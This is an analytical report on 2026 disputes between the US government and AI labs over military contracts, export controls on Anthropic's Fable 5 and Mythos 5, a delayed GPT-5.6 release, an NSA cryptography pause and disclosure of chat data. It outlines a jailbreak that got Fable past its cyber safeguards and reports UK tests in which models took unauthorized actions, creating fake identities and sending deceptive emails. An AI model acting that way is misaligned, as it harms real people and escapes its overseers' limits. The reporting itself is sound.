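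Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI then added a ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the published terms seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, but that OpenAI had released only a small part of the contract and other clauses might weaken that guarantee. Still, a few days of public anger led OpenAI to secure a written restriction that it had failed to get, or hadn't asked for, in its first negotiation.

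In late April, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan reported that, under the agreement, the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock read the contract as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses, which may be the most important clause in any of the 2026 agreements. Google has apparently promised in advance to loosen its models when the government asks, whereas Crypto AG's founder weakened his machines for the Americans as a favor.

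About 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal before it was final, and the number of signatures later reached about 1,000. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the deal "shameful". Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, and kept the contract.

The 2026 letter drew a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 petition, although Google had more than doubled in size, so the share of employees who signed fell from nearly 5 percent to about half a percent. Former and current employees gave Fortune several reasons. Layoffs had made people more afraid for their jobs, and the closed mailing lists made it harder to organize. Many staff did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them about it. The company could also point out that its competitors had signed similar terms and that Anthropic had suffered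 heavily for refusing.

Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In addition, 38 people who work on AI at major companies told Lin that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

Anthropic's management was already defending the limits that protesters elsewhere wanted, and it appears to have faced no comparable revolt. On February 27 Amodei sent employees a memo that dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The Information published the leaked memo on March 4, and the government later cited it in court as evidence that it could not trust the company. Lin gave this little weight because nothing showed that Hegseth had seen the memo when he made his decision. Sending it was still an avoidable mistake,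 since a company in a dispute with an agency should assume that the agency will eventually read what it tells its staff.

### Who should set the limits

Neuberger thinks Anthropic "overreached". In her view, the government alone is responsible for keeping the country safe, so a company should not add restrictions to those that Congress and the courts have set. She thinks that if Anthropic found surveillance law inadequate, it should have shown Congress what AI can do and argued for a better law. She does want labs to explain to the military how their models fail, so long as officials make the decisions.

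The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in the appeals court, makes the more practical argument that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

One episode in the negotiations supports both arguments. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander cannot reasonably wait for a software company to answer a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company may have meant the offer as a concession. But the military can plan around a fixed written limit more easily than one the supplier may or may not waive on the day.

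The main reply to Neuberger is that the law lags behind the technology, as she accepts. In her example, collecting Americans' data in bulk is generally unlawful, but an agency may buy much of the same information from commercial data brokers, and AI can turn scattered purchases into a detailed picture of a person's life. Neuberger says it is unclear why the Pentagon wanted to do this, since the FBI would normally handle domestic terrorism cases. If so, Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have hindered the military little.

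Six Democratic senators took a middle position in letters that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in March. They wrote that Congress bears the ultimate responsibility for rules on military AI, but that companies can reasonably set their own safeguards until it acts. They also asked OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Elon Musk's xAI whether engineers with security clearances could warn executives without clearances if they saw misuse, and whether any contract stopped the companies from telling Congress.

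This position has a weakness too. Congress can take a very long time to act, and company safeguards may not last that long. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance without any change in the law.

Another reply is that a seller may choose its terms. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the appeals ruling treats open, lawful license conditions as if they were sabotage. Commercial software routinely comes with such conditions, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. The argument would be weaker if every leading lab insisted on the same limits, because they would then be setting military policy together. But OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar "lawful use" terms by early May, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from.

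The Pentagon could therefore have ended the dispute on February 27 by declining to renew a contract. Neuberger's argument supports that outcome, because it would have left military decisions with the military. The argument is a much weaker justification for telling every defense contractor to cut ties with Anthropic. By July 2026, Congress was considering a provision in the next defense bill that would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

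## Holding back models: Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

In June 2026 the government asked two developers to hold back finished models. On June 12 officials told Anthropic to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic objected, and within hours the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreigners' access to both models. Later that month officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

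### Testing agreements and the June 2 order

By then the government was testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements in August 2024 with the Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. As NIST describes them, the agreements cover testing and research but include no power to stop a release.

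On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, after shelving a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the partners get the model. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's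 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A commentary in Just Security argued that the President could not have created one without a statute authorizing it. Ten days later the Commerce Department invoked a statute for that purpose.

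### What happened before the letter

Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company gave it first to 12 launch partners, through Project Glasswing, to help them fix their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the program then ran into trouble. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organizations, which the administration approved, and later said it had added about 50 others. The *Washington Post* reported that one was a South Korean telecom firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had asked it to cut off a telecom company and that it quickly did so. By that account, Anthropic had granted at least one informal request that spring. But the longer list damaged trust, and the NSA was pushing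 for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable, the public version, has much stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos went only to Glasswing partners. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told the government several times that Fable would launch on June 9, and nobody objected.

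Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

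Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Dario Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat.

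Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the directive arrived and mentions no earlier request. But people on both sides have described an informal request to withdraw the models hours before that. Anthropic did not grant it, and the models stayed up until about 10 p.m.

It is less certain whether Anthropic refused outright. Amodei spent the calls arguing that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision, which suggests that officials understood his answer as a refusal. The evidence that he refused to repair the flaw is much weaker. Nobody could have built and tested a repair in 90 minutes, and Anthropic's eventual fix took more than two weeks. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic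 had moved to fix the problem or paused access. If that is true, Anthropic would have lost less by pausing Fable for a few days while it demanded the evidence.

### The order and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It exempted citizens and lawful residents.

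The directive took the form of an "is informed" letter, which Commerce has regularly sent confidentially to chip companies about specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the letter's breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick cited a rule on exports that help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for shutting out users in Britain. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The harder legal question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if it releases the technology itself. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the Commerce Department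 said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code.

Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay finds the reply weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though people can reverse engineer it with enough work. By contrast, the essay concludes that giving a foreigner access to a model's weights probably is a release, so a lab has less room to contest an order that concerns the weights themselves.

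Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued over it on June 23. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied and negotiated.

### The evidence about the jailbreak

Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, but it reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. This turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

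Amazon's researchers also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

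Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used it, though the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter. Anthropic had every reason to play the problem down, but its case on this jailbreak is much stronger because it named the models it had tested, so others could repeat the comparison. The officials' reported statements came with no test results for outsiders to check.

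### Who lost access

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". A British member of parliament said hospitals had been using Fable before the shutdown. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that whoever controls a country's AI infrastructure can shut it off.

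The order also hurt the NSA. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts learned they would lose the model. The agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. A US official told the *Economist*'s defense editor that the NSA's red teams, which break into the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing. The agency had apparently lobbied for export controls without securing an exception for its own staff.

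### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14, but the first talks stalled. On June 26 Lutnick let listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls ended on June 30 and Fable returned on July 1. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In early July Mythos 5 was still open only to a small group of American organizations.

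Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which the company told users. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff, and a large amount of computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work, but by the end of the month officials had obtained much more than their June 12 request to take down or fix one model.

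### OpenAI agrees to wait

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the White House since before the order against Anthropic. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24 Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

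None of the reports mentions any legal power behind the request. OpenAI complied and told the public. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, the company said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that this process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. Altman posted that this was "bad news", since OpenAI had planned an open launch that day.

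OpenAI gave the model to about 20 partners. It wrote only that it had shared their names with the government, but it told reporters that the government had approved them. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. If the Stored Communications Act covers a lab's service, the lab may not give the government its customers' names without their consent or another exception, so it should ask each partner for consent first.

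CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. The administration gave its approval on July 8, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. Altman described the process to CNBC as a "collaborative back and forth". Quartz reported that he also confirmed continuing talks with the administration about a possible government equity stake. The government was therefore discussing an investment in OpenAI while deciding when the company could sell its best model, which is a bad position for both sides.

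OpenAI's wait lasted 13 days, and Fable was gone for almost three weeks. The difference in harm was larger than the difference in time, because OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had to take a working product away from people who were using it. Officials raised their concerns with OpenAI before the launch, when a delay would still do little harm. Anthropic had similar conversations with the government before June 9, including joint testing of Fable's safeguards, and says it heard no objection.

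### Meta

In emails, the administration pressed Meta, the last major American developer without a testing agreement, to submit its models. The *New York Times* reported the pressure in June, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). Meta had released Muse Spark, its first closed flagship model, in April. A spokesperson said the company expected to sign an agreement soon. No report describes a threat in the emails, but Meta received the request in the same month that Anthropic lost its two best models, so its executives could have inferred one.

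### Licensing without a license

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank he writes for, also opposes formal approval of AI models. But he argues that a formal system would at least be more predictable, because regulators would have to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies could appeal. After June, nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable too dangerous or safe again.

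*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reaches nearly the same conclusion. It warns that favoritism could give one political party early access to a model as a "trusted partner" before an election while the other gets none. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and says Congress should consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night of the order, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute.

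The lack of an appeal matters even more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Legion Legaltech could sue over Lutnick's letter because it was a signed document with a legal citation. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no order to challenge, because OpenAI had decided to cooperate. That customer would have the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who lost because they could not show that officials, rather than the companies, had caused their harm.

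The government has a good answer on the underlying danger, since Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

Later tests supported the concern. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the results are evidence about the underlying models but only weak evidence about Fable as the public used it.

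An administration official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos must go through the government first so it can make sure its national security systems are ready. That is a sensible reason for a short delay. Officials also applied the same capability standard to OpenAI, a company on much better terms with the White House, which makes it less likely that the June 12 order was simply revenge for the Pentagon dispute. But they applied it to OpenAI only after the order against Anthropic had drawn heavy criticism.

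Even given the danger, officials could have sent Amazon's report to Anthropic and asked for a reply by the next day. A cyber law expert told Bloomberg Government that labs may now see less reason to work with the government voluntarily if sharing a model can lead to a sudden ban. Companies that find a jailbreak may likewise hesitate to give officials a warning like Amazon's.

### The August framework

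On August 4 the White House met with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they agreed to the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. The administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from people familiar with the talks:

- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither phrase has a clear definition.
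- Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a nearly finished state.
- Officials from several agencies run the review, and the models stay in secure facilities that log all access.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside it.

Axios reported another term, under which the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. This could slow labs' work, since they use their unreleased models for research and coding, but it would also give the government some control over how companies use powerful models internally, which the June order did not mention.

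The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Small American labs that publish their weights also escape the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Secrecy also weakens the companies' position, because a developer that thinks officials have asked for more than the framework allows cannot show customers, investors or reporters the text.

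## The NSA and the labs' cryptography research in 2026

In the fall of 2026 the NSA reportedly asked the leading AI labs to pause research on breaking encryption. Nobody has publicly named a law that required them to agree. When officials asked OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6, customers could see that the product was late. But the cryptography research was unpublished work on unreleased models, so the labs could stop it without outsiders noticing.

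Encryption protects bank logins and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, so a new weakness in a common cipher is both an opportunity and a danger for the agency.

### From the summer talks to the joint statement

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the matter to private conversations between the Trump administration and the labs that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, which was already testing their models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

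On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic "in recent weeks" to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, gave more exact dates in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Reuters also reported that Google had almost halted its research in November.

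If the October date is right, Anthropic received the request soon after an appeals court sided with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, over the supply-chain designation. No report describes a threat, but Anthropic's executives knew that the designation had come after they refused the department in February.

The secret began to come out on Monday, November 30, when The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA (2026) said AI companies had come forward to "responsibly disclose recent discoveries" that affected some encryption in current use. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director added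 that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the call that day.

The *Financial Times* reported on December 3 that unpublished findings at the two labs had prompted the warning. By then people were falsely claiming online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had fallen sharply. On December 5 the two companies published a joint statement, which the White House reposted alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the government and the labs as coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

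### What the companies confirm

In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

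Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, supports the central claim. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

The companies did not mention a pause or a request for one. Those claims, and several related ones, rest on people who would not be named:

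| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources of the *Times* and of Reuters; VandeHei also reports it |
| It wanted further work kept to a small team coordinating with the agency | Unnamed sources of the *Times* |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused | Reuters' two sources; VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all did |
| The NSA is drafting tighter rules for this research | Reuters' two sources |
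| The administration has rejected or pulled back "several models" | VandeHei, who names no source |

The claim that the request was made is the best supported of these. Three news organizations reported it within four days, although some of their sources may be the same people. Sam Altman came close to confirming it on a podcast broadcast on December 6, when he said the government had "correctly" claimed the right to decide "who sees what when" in this research. The companies' joint statement also cites an argument against slowing legitimate research, which would be odd if nobody had asked them to slow down.

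VandeHei's claim about rejected models is weaker. He calls the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models something like "a secret regulatory regime" but doesn't identify the rejected ones. His count may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were public.

The NSA responded on December 8, telling Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency described its work with the labs as a joint defense against foreign spies. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presented the statement as pushback against the reports of a pause, but the quoted words do not deny that the agency asked for one. An official who saw a halt in one field as a security measure could have written them honestly. The companies' 2013 denials of "direct access" were accurate in the same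 narrow way.

It is also unclear what the pause covered. In the week of the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. The company said it was now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, though the method posed no practical threat. If Anthropic had been holding back since October, it may have finished this work earlier, or the request may have covered only attacks on the older ciphers.

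### Reasons to agree

Officials seem to worry most about theft. According to VandeHei, some in the intelligence agencies fear that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress in breaking encryption. The labs are responsible for their own security, and the NSA says foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting their models, research, and people". Spies cannot steal a method that a lab has not yet discovered, and a small team is easier to protect than a whole research department.

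A pause might also give defenders time to replace weak ciphers, which takes years. An executive order this year moved federal agencies' deadline up from 2035 to 2030, and Google's own target is 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Some devices have built-in cryptography that is hard to update, so their owners may have to buy new hardware. The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, so a working attack would expose old secrets as well as new ones.

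The government also has a better claim to be involved here than in most AI research. Altman called encryption a "special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. VandeHei, who judged the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking", writes that only the NSA has the staff and skills to test top models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. The agency's conduct in December also counts in its favor, because it could have kept the findings for its codebreakers but warned the public, and sooner than the labs had expected.

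### Reasons to refuse

The main objection is that other people will find the same weaknesses. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would freely do the work that Americans could not.

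The dates support them. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The lead in codebreaking may differ from the general lead. But if 90 days is roughly right, a pause long enough to cover even the labs' own switch to new encryption would use up the whole lead, and one lasting until 2030 would far exceed it. A short pause could still make sense, for instance while a lab improves its security.

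Stopping the research also means that defenders learn less. As the two companies pointed out, cryptographers trust a cipher because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. This applies to the new standards as well as the old ones. Governments are telling everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography quickly, and Anthropic's published work gave them a reason to watch two of the main post-quantum standards more closely. A broad pause could have stopped that work too.

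These objections are much weaker against secrecy about a particular result. The labs are withholding their methods, but a bank can act on the NSA's advice without them. I think a lab has a good case for keeping a dangerous finding within a small group for a while, but a poor case for agreeing to an open-ended halt in the search for others.

The pause has also frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers at the labs, according to Reuters' sources. One source said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' work so that they could no longer read it. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models for two weeks.

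The NSA also collects foreign intelligence. If it learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could use it against foreign targets while American companies still depended on the broken cipher. Its promotion of Dual_EC_DRBG gives outsiders a reason to worry about this, although its December warning is evidence to the contrary. A private arrangement would let the agency choose between exploiting and disclosing a weakness without outsiders knowing there was a choice to make.

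The public cannot check such an arrangement. Nobody has published its terms or said how long it lasts, and the companies have withheld the dates that would show how quickly they reported the weaknesses. Lawmakers were already criticizing the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August, as Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. CAISI, now called CAISSI, might have served as a check on the NSA because it belongs to the Commerce Department and also heard from the labs. But its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News.

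Secrecy also made it hard for the labs to explain what they had found, so the public had to make sense of an official warning, a set of unrelated Anthropic papers and a false rumor about RSA, all in one week. The joint statement cleared up some of the confusion, but it came three days after the warning.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Shortly before the reported pause, the three labs involved had signed a voluntary pact with the President, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, when Trump hosted technology leaders at the White House. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

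The one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at the companies, with some checks by outside evaluators and some by independent boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu summarized the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Dario Amodei signed but told reporters the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

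Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on October 4 Trump chose Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, whose work includes reaching out to AI companies. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he became responsible for both friendly outreach to the labs and the agency that wanted them to stop work. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice.

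In his statement of December 5, Clayton wrote that "cooperation among these companies and the federal government is essential" to commercial leadership and national security. An appeal to cooperation carries more weight with companies that have just signed the Accord with the President. A signatory that refuses the next request risks looking as if it has broken its word, even if the Accord doesn't cover that request. The Accord adds nothing to the government's legal powers. The terms that Basu and Mascellino describe concern how companies control and audit themselves, and include nothing about stopping research or reporting findings to the NSA.

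The NSA's draft rules go much further than the Accord. According to Reuters' sources, the agency has shown the companies proposals to require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers, and to let the agency see significant findings first. The labs' new safeguards already do some of what the second proposal would require. The government often requires clearances for people who do sensitive work on its behalf, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

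Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. If the government required clearances, that would be its strictest limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs. Experts and large companies have publicly objected that research controls would hurt national security, as Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. They could object because the proposals leaked. Formal rules would at least give the labs a text to challenge in court, as Lutnick's letter did for Legion Legaltech in June.

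## Chatbot conversations: what AI companies hand over

The labs could agree to stop their cryptography research because it was their own, which is not true of users' conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published rules for giving those conversations to governments. Under these rules, all three refuse an agency's informal request for someone's chats unless a life is in danger. But since early 2026 Canadian ministers have pressed OpenAI to report more users to the police on its own initiative. US law is also less clear about chatbots than about email.

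### What the companies hold

A chatbot company stores what people type, the answers they get and the files they upload. If the chatbot has a memory, the company also stores its notes about the user, and if it works as an agent, a log of its actions. Like other online services, the company has users' names, email addresses, login times and payment details. Its safety systems flag some conversations as dangerous, and a human reviewer may add an opinion. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that a chatbot that remembers more is more useful to its user, but also gives police a fuller record of that person's life.

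AI companies keep chat data for different lengths of time. OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. Temporary chats and the outputs of its paid API have also had a 30-day limit, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Its policy at the time allowed it to keep chats that broke its rules for two years, and the scores its safety classifiers gave them for seven. Google's Gemini app has by default deleted conversations after 18 months, though Google could keep conversations for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Companies generally keep account and payment records for at least as long as the account exists.

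A court can override these limits. In May 2025 the judge in the *New York Times* copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have erased, including deleted chats, and the requirement lasted until September. That November a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). By comparison, OpenAI gave governments the contents of 84 accounts in the second half of 2025.

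### What they promise

OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent before it gives an American agency account records, and a warrant or equivalent before it gives chats. Officials must file requests through an online portal, not by phone. In an emergency, they must explain the danger, why there is no time for legal process, and how the data would prevent the harm. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and asks the Irish authorities to provide an order approved by a judge. Other foreign governments can sometimes use their own legal process and must otherwise go through treaties or similar channels.

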